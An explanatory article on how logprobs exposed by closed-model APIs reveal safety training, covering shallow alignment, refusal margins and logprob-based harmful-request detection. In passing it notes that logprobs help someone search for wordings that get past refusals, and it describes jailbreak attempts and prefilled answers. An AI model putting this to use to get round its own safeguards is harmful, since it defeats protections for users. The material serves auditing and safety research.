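# What exposed token probabilities reveal about a closed model's safety training

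## What are token probabilities, and how much of them does a closed model show?

A large language model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, on its own computers. Customers use the model through an API, a programming interface that accepts text and sends text back. Some APIs also return a few of the probabilities the model assigned at each step. Customers mostly use these for routine jobs such as sorting documents. Researchers have also used them to measure how close a model came to refusing a request, work out the size of one of its layers, and detect that the company has altered it.

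### From text to probabilities

At each step, a neural network turns the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The length d is called the hidden dimension and is often a few thousand. The model then multiplies h by a large matrix W, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary, to get one raw score per token, called a logit. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, put the vocabulary of OpenAI's models at more than 100,000 tokens. A fairly short vector therefore determines a very long list of logits, which lets an outsider estimate d.

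Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Writing zᵢ for the logit of token i and pᵢ for its probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

where v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose a user has sent a borderline request and the vocabulary holds just three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "That", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model will most likely open with "Sorry", but about one time in four it will open with "Sure".

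Adding 5 to every logit makes them 7, 6 and 5. The exponentials grow to 1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4, but the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. They stay the same for any constant c, because exp(z + c) equals exp(c) times exp(z), and the factor exp(c) cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits.

APIs report probabilities as logprobs, their natural logarithms. In the example these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and the more negative the number, the less likely the token. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows that each logprob is the token's logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, here 2.41, so neighbouring logprobs differ by 1, just as the logits do. Someone who sees every logprob therefore knows every logit up to that unknown constant. In exact arithmetic the logprobs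 don't reveal the constant, but computers round, and Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can leak it.

### What an API returns, and what the user can set

The table shows four different kinds of output for the three-token example, in a case where the model opened with "Sorry".

| The API returns | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Text only | "Sorry" |
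| Logprob of the chosen token | "Sorry", −0.41 |
| Top-k logprobs, with k = 2 | "Sorry", −0.41; "Sure", −1.41 |
| Target scoring of "That" | −2.41 |

Top-k logprobs cover only the k most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, allows k up to 20 and warns that support differs between models. Twenty tokens are a tiny part of a list of 100,000, but they often hold nearly all of the probability. Many services return no logprobs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Google withdrew them from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

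In target scoring, the user supplies a text and asks for the probability the model assigns to it. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "I" has probability 0.6, "cannot" then has 0.5 and "help" then has 0.9, the phrase "I cannot help" has probability 0.27. Logprobs are added instead of multiplied, so −0.51, −0.69 and −0.11 give −1.31. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too much, applies this to refusals by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able".

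Target scoring is easy on an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The chip company FuriosaAI's documentation, *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs*, shows how to request logprobs for the prompt's tokens, an option that comes from vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Closed APIs may offer logprobs for the text they generate but not for the prompt. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) faced this limit with two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. As a weaker substitute, it posed a yes-or-no question and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer. For one wording of the question, it had to discard five cases because "yes" or "no" was missing from the top-k list.

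Users can also change how the model picks its tokens by setting the temperature, a number T by which the sampling program divides all logits before applying softmax. With T = 0.5, the example logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.665 to 0.867. With T = 2, it falls to 0.506. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs at T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

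Logit bias is more selective, because it changes only the logits of tokens the user names. The user chooses a number to add to each one, between −100 and 100 in OpenAI's interface. Values near −100 ban a token, and values near 100 force it. In the example, adding 2 to the logit of "Sure" gives logits of 2 for "Sorry", 3 for "Sure" and 0 for "That", so "Sure" becomes the most likely token, with a probability of 0.705. The gap between the logits of "Sorry" and "That" is still 2. If an API computes its logprobs after adding the bias, a user can raise a low-ranked token into the top k, read its logprob, and subtract the effect of the bias. Finlayson and colleagues' method for recovering a model's full list of probabilities is based on this step, so top-k logprobs combined with logit bias can reveal much more than k numbers.

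### Why developers want the numbers

Developers ordinarily want logprobs because they can serve as confidence scores. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, has a model classify news headlines as technology, politics, sports or art. For "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", the model gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. A developer can accept answers above some threshold and send the rest to a person. Dong's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025), a guide for Google's customers, suggests looking at the gap between the two highest logprobs. In one example, a model classifying a lukewarm remark about a restaurant gave "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214 and "Positive" −4.8219. That gap is wide enough to skip review, but a narrow one would flag the case as ambiguous. Developers also use logprobs to decide when to show an autocomplete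 suggestion and to check whether a retrieved document supports an answer.

A logprob measures how strongly the model favours a token, but showing that the token is correct requires separate evidence. In one test in OpenAI's guide, the model had to judge whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions. It answered "True" with a probability of 99.59% for a question that the article covered only in part.

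### Why identical requests return slightly different numbers

Sending the same prompt to a closed model twice will often produce slightly different logprobs, because the logits themselves vary between calls. Temperature doesn't cause this variation, since it affects the random choice of a token, which happens after the model has computed its logits.

Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme case in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums, so a busy server computes slightly different logits from a quiet one. Thinking Machines ran one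 prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large open model and got 80 distinct answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the software kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the probabilities directly, with 50 runs per configuration on small open models. Probabilities between roughly 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits fluctuated by similar amounts across the whole range. Softmax explains the difference, because a small change δ in one token's logit changes its probability by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

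A small change δ in a token's logit changes its logprob by about (1 − p)δ, where p is the token's probability. If a token has probability 0.001, raising its logit by 0.1 raises its probability by only about 0.0001 but its logprob by almost 0.1. This matters for anyone studying rare outputs, because the logprobs of unlikely tokens are about as unstable as their logits, even though their probabilities look stable.

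Commercial services add further variation because successive requests may run on different machines. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in 2025 and found that each token's logprob varied around an average. They treat every returned logprob as a sample from a distribution, so an outsider who wants a precise value has to repeat the request and average the results.

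### Safety training and levels of access

A newly pretrained model has learned to continue nearly any kind of text, including text that would help someone do harm. In safety training, developers then train the model further on harmful requests paired with the answers they want, and on judgements about which of several answers is better, until it refuses such requests or limits its answer to what is safe. This changes the weights and therefore the logits. After a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal should become more likely relative to tokens that begin a compliant answer. Many companies also put separate filters around the model to screen requests and answers. A filter can block a request without changing the model's probabilities, so a refusal may come from a filter rather than from safety training. One way to tell the two apart is to test a "helpful-only" version, a model without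 the harmlessness training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists such versions among the things a developer could make available to outside evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal numbers, such as logprobs, logits or some of the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its logits). White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and all activations. A customer who receives five or twenty logprobs per token has very shallow grey-box access, but even that is useful. An answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries takes about a thousand samples to appear even once, whereas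 a logprob, if the API returns the right one, shows the answer's probability immediately.

The terms for levels of access to a model are not settled. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has a system's logs and prompts but none of the model's internals, and Chauvin and colleagues call their method black-box although it uses logprobs. Outsiders usually get little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion.

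### Behaviour, architecture and change

Logprobs can support inferences about three things, but only one of them, the model's behaviour, bears directly on safety training. Another is architecture, which is how the model is built, including details such as its hidden dimension. Knowing the architecture may help a competitor, but two models with the same architecture can have had entirely different safety training, or none.

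A change means that the model behind an API is no longer the same. The company might have retrained it to refuse more or less, moved it to new hardware, or switched to a cheaper, less precise version. Chauvin and colleagues state that their test cannot separate these causes. A detected change therefore gives an auditor a reason to look at the model again, but doesn't show whether it has become safer.

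Behaviour is whether the model refuses a given request and how likely it was to do otherwise. Safety training is meant to change this behaviour, and logprobs measure it directly, but only for one prompt and one position in the answer at a time. A strong preference for "Sorry" as the first token doesn't show what the model would write if the answer had begun with "Sure".

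## Where does safety training leave its mark in the probabilities?

Researchers study what safety training changes by comparing a model's probabilities before and after it. Companies that sell closed models offer only the later version, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models. Their developers often publish both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which has also been through safety and instruction-following training.

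### Measuring the difference at one position

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. The researcher gives both models the same request and the same beginning of an answer, and each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Writing pᵢ for the aligned model's probability of token i and qᵢ for the base model's, the divergence at that position is:

D = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pᵥ ln(pᵥ/qᵥ)

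where v is again the size of the vocabulary. Each logarithm is the gap between the two models' logprobs for one token, so D is the average gap, weighted by the aligned model's probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In the three-token example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "That" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose that before safety training the logit of "Sorry" was −1 instead of 2, and the other two logits were the same. The base model's probabilities would then be 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, in the same order. Training would have raised the logprob of "Sorry" by 2 and lowered the other two by 1 each, so D = 0.665 × 2 − 0.245 − 0.090, or about 1.0. Further into the answer, the aligned model might give three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 where the base model gives 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09, which makes D only about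 0.001. D also depends on the direction of the comparison, and swapping the two models in the first case gives 0.73.

The result also depends on the text the researcher gives the models. Two models can assign very different next-token probabilities when continuing a harmful answer but nearly the same ones when continuing a refusal.

### The 2024 finding: a difference in the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, and their aligned versions. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards disabled to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark, then computed the divergence at every position along those answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first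 few tokens than later, a pattern they named shallow safety alignment.

In the same study, the aligned Llama model opened its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions, as judged by GPT-4. Starting their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening likely.

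Qi and colleagues trace the pattern to the training material. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the training has few chances to change what would follow one.

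These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but the description is still used. *SafeSteer* (2026) applies it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and locates the model's safety behaviour in the first few output tokens. Further along in the model's own text, the tokens that the method selected as safety-relevant were mostly line breaks and other formatting.

That failure points to a weakness in the comparison itself. An aligned chat model differs from its base model in more than safety, because it has also learned to follow instructions and lay out its answers. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) has the same problem, since it identifies "safety tokens" by the gap in probability between an instruction-following model and its pretrained counterpart. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, gives an idea of the problem's size. The paper sorts the tokens on which the two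 models diverged most. Of these, 29.0% bear on safety, such as by stating an intent or naming a risk, and they accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. Style accounted for the rest of the divergence, slightly more than half.

### Why early positions change most

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation, which is that an answer's next words become easier to predict once it has taken a direction. They checked this on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for both refusals and harmful answers.

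Training has little effect on tokens the model already predicts confidently. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and each training step raises the logprob of the example's next token. The push on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.09 as the first token, 1 − p is 0.91. If it already gives "cannot" a probability of 0.99 after "I apologize, but I", 1 − p is 0.01.

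Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. Suppose that, beyond some position, the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. Then the probabilities at those later positions change with the weights at a rate of at most C√(2ε), where C bounds how fast the logits can change. A small first training step therefore barely changes these probabilities. The later tokens remain nearly as predictable as before, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. After a fixed number of sufficiently small steps, the later distributions are still close to the base model's. The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, but not reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

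The theorem needs probabilities close to 1, but ordinary prose is less predictable. Lyu and colleagues count values around 0.5 as high, since a sentence can usually continue in several equivalent ways. But with ε = 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound rules nothing out. Their measurements support a weaker version, in which later positions still get a push, but a smaller one than the opening gets.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

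If shallowness comes from the training material and method, other methods should be able to produce a different pattern, and several papers from 2026 report one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much safety training lowered the logprob of each token in harmful answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average drop was 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. A drop of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a drop of 9.0 about 8,100 times. Because even the baseline lowered the probability of these later tokens, "shallow" means that most of the change is in the first few tokens, not all of it.

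Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, show both patterns. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tracks the divergence from the base model along the reasoning. With two earlier approaches, STAR-1 and SafeChain, the divergence was either low throughout or declined as the reasoning grew longer, but with the paper's own method it stayed higher throughout. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning that rewards a model for recognising harmful intent in its reasoning. The divergence stayed high through both the reasoning and the final answer on safety data, but low on general data. The base model was already a reasoning model that could follow instructions, so this comparison measures safety training more cleanly than one with a purely pretrained model. The two results are not independent, because Liu and Sun worked on both papers, and each paper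 favours its own method.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, moved the decision to a position they chose. Their models, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, first write a line assessing what the user wants, then a label such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then a reply. To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared trained and untrained models under the same written instructions. The divergence between them spread over the positions where the assessment normally stands, peaked near the label's usual position and then faded. They measured it along ordinary answers from the original model, which contain neither an assessment nor a label, so the peak matches a position in the text rather than an actual decision.

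A second experiment gives better evidence that the label affects the reply. On 104 harmful requests, the researchers filled in the label themselves and let the model write only the reply. After REFUSE, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. Safety fell sharply in the untrained models after COMPLY, but much less in the trained ones. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the choice of label.

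A signal can also appear across the whole answer, and measuring it requires no base model for comparison. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy, which is the average of −ln p over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. They ran 1,000 attempts to get around the safety training of four small open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, entropy averaged 0.477 per token in safe refusals and 1.161 in harmful answers, a gap of 0.684. The gaps in the other three models were between 0.365 and 0.502. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have internal knowledge of when to refuse. A simpler possible explanation is that refusals are formulaic, and any formulaic text has low entropy.

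### When the reasoning is hidden

Some closed services hide a model's reasoning and return only the final answer. The first visible token may then come hundreds or thousands of tokens after the model started to write. Its logprob is still correct, but it depends on the particular reasoning that came before it.

Suppose the hidden reasoning ends in a decision to refuse in 70% of runs, after which "Sorry" has a probability of 0.99. In the other 30% it ends in a decision to answer, after which "Sorry" has a probability of 0.01. Over many runs, the answer starts with "Sorry" 69.6% of the time, which corresponds to a logprob of −0.36. But a single call returns either −0.01 or −4.61. Both values suggest near-certainty because the decision was already made in the hidden reasoning. The user has to send the request many times and average the probabilities to find the 69.6%, which removes most of the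 advantage of logprobs over counting refusals.

The visible answer may also be a poor guide to the reasoning. Sun and colleagues used a benchmark that grades the two separately. After reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, a 14-billion-parameter model answered safely in 98.25% of cases, but its reasoning passed in only 12.25%. First-token logprobs from the answer would have shown a model that refuses reliably.

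The size of these effects on a commercial service is an open question. Sun and colleagues measured divergence on open models whose reasoning they could read, and Ma and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning for their measurements.

### Detecting harmful requests from the first token

A model may answer a harmful request and still give refusal words more probability than it would after a harmless one. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector based on this difference, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection). It uses the probabilities of the first answer token, so it can flag a request before the model has written anything.

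The researchers first ran a small test of Llama 2 on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. Sampling 100 answers to each request and counting the refusals told the two groups apart with 80.5% accuracy. The logit of "Sorry" as the first token, which takes a single computation, reached 81.0%. The methods differed more when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless requests. Counting refusals then caught none of the harmful requests, while the logit of "I", which usually begins a refusal when it comes first, caught 31%. Counting failed because the model appears to have refused some harmless requests in all 100 samples, so any threshold that caught a harmful request would also have flagged those.

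The full detector uses the whole vocabulary. It converts each token's probability pᵢ into log-odds, ln pᵢ − ln(1 − pᵢ), and rescales the result using the average and spread in the training data. Calling the rescaled number fᵢ, the score of a request is:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wᵥfᵥ + b

The estimated probability that the request is harmful is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). This is logistic regression, a standard way to fit weights w and a constant b to labelled examples. Hu and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to nearly zero, so the score depends on relatively few tokens.

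They trained the main version, based on Llama-2-7B, on 4,698 harmless and 384 harmful ToxicChat requests and tested it on another 4,721 harmless and 362 harmful ones. They repeated this with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a larger collection of chatbot conversations, training on 6,535 requests and testing on 7,019. They compared the detector with Llama Guard, an open model that screens requests, and OpenAI's Moderation API. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each detector caught at two false-alarm rates.

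| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% false alarms | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.22 | 42.54 | 88.65 | 66.85 |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 33.98 | 8.29 | 43.66 | 2.00 |
| Llama Guard | 49.72 | 5.25 | 67.52 | 7.29 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 38.95 | 6.08 | 81.59 | 63.74 |

On ToxicChat, MULI caught 154 of the 362 harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about five harmless requests flagged by mistake. Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o directly whether each request was toxic. GPT-4o caught 71.8% of the harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, while MULI caught 86.7% at the same rate. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's Moderation API came close to MULI and did slightly better at the strictest setting, a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

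MULI had an advantage in these tests because it had trained on requests from the same collection. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained it on one collection and tested it on the other. After training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, it caught 33.43% of harmful ToxicChat requests at a 0.1% false alarm rate, still far more than either competitor. After training on ToxicChat, it caught 31.31% of harmful LMSYS-Chat-1M requests, about half as many as OpenAI's system. On a third collection, which neither version had trained on, MULI caught about 25%, compared with roughly 15% for each competitor.

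It is less clear how much of the signal comes from safety training. Hu and colleagues point out that, among five Llama models, those that better resisted attempts to bypass their safety training also made better detectors. But their detector built on GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training, caught 9.39% of harmful ToxicChat requests at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, more than either competitor. GPT-2 was never trained to refuse, so its first-token probabilities must vary with the subject or wording of the request. Some of the signal in Llama 2 probably has the same source. Llama-2-7B caught 43.92%, but it is also larger and newer than GPT-2, so safety training can't account for the whole difference.

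The detector's weights are also mixed evidence. In the version trained on the most ToxicChat data, the weights for "Unable" and "Cannot" ranked in the top 1%, as expected if the detector picks up suppressed refusals. But the weight for "Sorry" fell in the range where weights are usually close to zero.

The GPT-2 result shows that first-token probabilities can separate harmful from harmless requests even in a model that doesn't refuse. The errors show that this separation follows a request's tone as well as its danger. "Tell me something risque" was one of the highest-scoring harmless requests. One of the lowest-scoring harmful requests asked for "Walter whites recipe", which names a fictional maker of methamphetamine but contains no alarming word.

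### What carries over to closed models

The divergence measurements can't be made directly on a closed model, because outsiders can't query the version from before safety training. Finlayson and colleagues' method can recover a full list of probabilities from some APIs, but only for the released model. Anyone can repeat Qi and colleagues' count of stock refusal openings, since it needs only text. Sun and colleagues included two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, in one safety comparison, but they also scored text rather than probabilities.

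Hu and colleagues likewise ran MULI only on open models and used OpenAI's products only for comparison. One side experiment bears on whether MULI could work through an API. When they replaced log-odds with the plain logprobs that APIs return, the detection rate on ToxicChat at 0.1% false alarms was still 42.54%. With untransformed probabilities, it fell to 0.28%. Taking logarithms spreads out the differences between very small probabilities, so the detector seems to rely on unlikely tokens, which a top-20 list leaves out. They didn't test a version restricted to the top k. Performance also fell to 18.23% when they ran Llama-2-7B in a compressed, less precise form, so a detector fitted to a closed model could degrade if the provider made a similar change.

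Entropy gives unlikely tokens little weight, so it is easier to approximate from such a list, but Shen and colleagues' results again come from open models. An outsider measuring safety training in a closed model is limited to quantities that can be computed from a few logprobs, without a base model. The most direct is the refusal margin, which compares the probabilities of refusal and compliant openings.

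## How precisely can an outsider locate the line between refusing and answering?

The refusal margin measures how strongly a model leans towards refusing a particular request. To compute it, an auditor sorts the likely opening tokens into those that usually begin a refusal and those that usually begin an answer, then adds up the probabilities in each group. Writing R for the total of the refusal openings and C for the total of the compliant ones:

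M = ln(R/C)

The margin M is positive when the model is more likely to open with a refusal and negative when it is more likely to open with an answer. At M = 0 the two are equally likely, and the request lies on the refusal boundary. The opening is a sensible place to measure because safety training changes the first few tokens most.

### A margin from five logprobs

Suppose an API returns the five most likely first tokens of the response to a borderline request:

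| Token | Logprob | Probability | Usually begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −0.22 | 0.80 | a refusal |
| "Sorry" | −2.30 | 0.10 | a refusal |
| "Here" | −3.51 | 0.03 | an answer |
| "Sure" | −4.61 | 0.01 | an answer |
| "To" | −4.61 | 0.01 | an answer |

The refusal openings total 0.90 and the compliant ones 0.05, so the margin M is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. The remaining 0.05 belongs to tokens the API didn't return. The margin would be ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 if all of those tokens begin answers, and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 if they all begin refusals. The true margin lies between 2.20 and 2.94, so the five returned probabilities are enough to place this request on the refusing side.

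The limits on the margin are looser when a model refuses firmly. If all five returned tokens are refusal openings and their probabilities total 0.999, the margin is at least ln(0.999/0.001) = 6.9, but the list sets no upper limit because it contains no compliant opening. A short list of logprobs therefore gives the most precise estimate near the boundary, where both kinds of opening are likely enough to appear.

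In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use a score similar to the margin. They add up the probabilities of the refusal openings to get R and treat every other token as a non-refusal, so their score is ln(R/(1 − R)), or 2.20 in the example. This needs no list of compliant openings, but it counts any refusal with an unlisted opening as compliance. They use the score because it takes less compute than generating the full response and judging it, which they note is more accurate.

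### What a continuous score saves

Without logprobs, an auditor has to send the same request many times and count the refusals. If the model answers with probability p, an estimate of p from n responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Estimating a 1% probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points therefore takes 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² = 2,475 responses. With logprobs, a single call can be about as precise. A probability of 1% is a logprob of −4.61, and an error of 0.2 in that logprob changes the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points. Anyone searching for a wording that gets past the refusal can also use logprobs to test each wording with fewer calls.

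Counting refusals also hides differences between requests. Margins of 5 and 9 correspond to roughly 0.7% and 0.01% chances of a compliant opening, but with 20 responses to each request, the model would most likely refuse both every time.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals of harmful requests, and tracked the total probability of a list of stock refusals. In the early and middle stages of training, that total reached about 10% for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. At temperature 0, a user would most likely still have received an ordinary description, so the change was easier to see in the total than in the text.

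The auditor saves less in cost than in calls, because a refusal usually becomes clear within a few tokens and the auditor can cut each response short. The precision also applies only to the opening of the response. Extra calls reduce random error but can't correct a score that ranks requests in the wrong order.

The line also moves with the sampling temperature. At T = 2, the five tokens in the example would give a margin of 1.18 instead of 2.89. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took the requests that each of seven open models refused at temperature 0 and sent them again at T = 2. On average, 91.9% of the new responses were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests, depending on the model, at least one response in ten was a coherent non-refusal. A margin computed at T = 1 can therefore overstate how reliably a model refuses when a customer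 raises the temperature.

### How well an opening predicts a refusal

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used the logprob of the opening "I can't" as a simple refusal score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. To check the score, they generated full responses to 11,000 requests, half of them harmful, and labelled each response with the help of a language model and human reviewers. Llama refused 3,516 requests. The phrase "I can't" covered about 88% of the refusals, but the score separated refused from answered requests with an AUROC of only 0.764.

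AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. An AUROC of 0.764 means that about 24 of every 100 such pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

Refusals with other openings can't account for all of these errors. If the score had ranked every "I can't" refusal above all the answered requests and every other refusal below them, 88% coverage would still have given an AUROC of 0.88. Unless coverage was much lower in the sample used for the AUROC, the score must also have misranked some requests that the model refused with "I can't".

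A measurement problem may be part of the reason. Habibi and colleagues place the cut-off between refusing and answering at logprobs of about −26 to −28, a probability of at most a few in a trillion. But they also report that the same model gives "I can't" an average probability of 0.63 on harmful requests. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the AUROC is weak evidence of how well a carefully computed score would do.

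Reading slightly further into the response works better. Howard and colleagues wrote a program that generates the most likely response and, after each token, compares it with a list of refusal openings specific to the model. An initial "I" counts as a possible refusal until later tokens rule it out. If the text keeps matching a refusal opening, the program returns that response. Otherwise, it starts again at the higher temperature. With this check, the share of refusals that survived at T = 2 rose from 91.9% to 98.3%. Of the requests that the models didn't refuse, the program left at least 98.1% to ordinary sampling. A few tokens are therefore usually enough to recognise a refusal, although this check gives only a yes or a no.

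### Why the same opening can mean different things

In tests that contrast plainly harmful requests with plainly harmless ones, "I" as the first token is a good sign of a refusal. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying chatbots, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average first-token probability of 0.95 after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that "I" opened most refusals and almost no compliant answers in their test set.

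Near the boundary, "I" is less reliable as a sign of refusal, because it also begins sentences such as "I suggest starting with the manual". If "I" in the earlier example is followed by "cannot" with probability 0.75 and by "suggest" with probability 0.20, the refusal total is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.70 and the compliant total is 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.21. The margin falls from 2.89 to 1.20, which is below the lower limit of 2.20 calculated earlier, because that limit allowed for tokens the API hadn't returned but not for a token placed in the wrong group.

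The auditor can often make this correction without extra access, because whenever the response starts with "I", the top-k list for the next position shows how it might continue. Even with one more token, it may still be unclear whether the response is a refusal. Llama-3.2 splits "I can't" into three tokens, and the first two could also begin "I can help".

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, avoided "I" for a similar reason, since "I am" is likely in almost any context. They compared the logits of "Sorry" and "Okay" in DeepSeek-R1-70B, an open reasoning model, on 100 harmless questions. The difference was about 3.4 times as large when the model skipped its reasoning as when it reasoned normally, which they interpret as a stronger tendency to refuse. That interpretation requires "Sorry" to have had the higher logit. The model actually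 refused only 3 of the 100 questions when it skipped its reasoning, so a large shift in a score like this can accompany very little change in behaviour.

### Models, languages and phrase length

The words that open a refusal vary between models. Arditi and colleagues use a different set of refusal tokens for each model family, and Epifantsev and colleagues had to include "As" as well as "I" for Qwen3-8B. Retraining can also change these words. If a new version opens its refusals with "Unfortunately" and the auditor's list lacks that word, the margin will drop even though the model refuses just as often. An auditor of a closed model therefore has to collect a new sample of refusals for every version and build the list from it.

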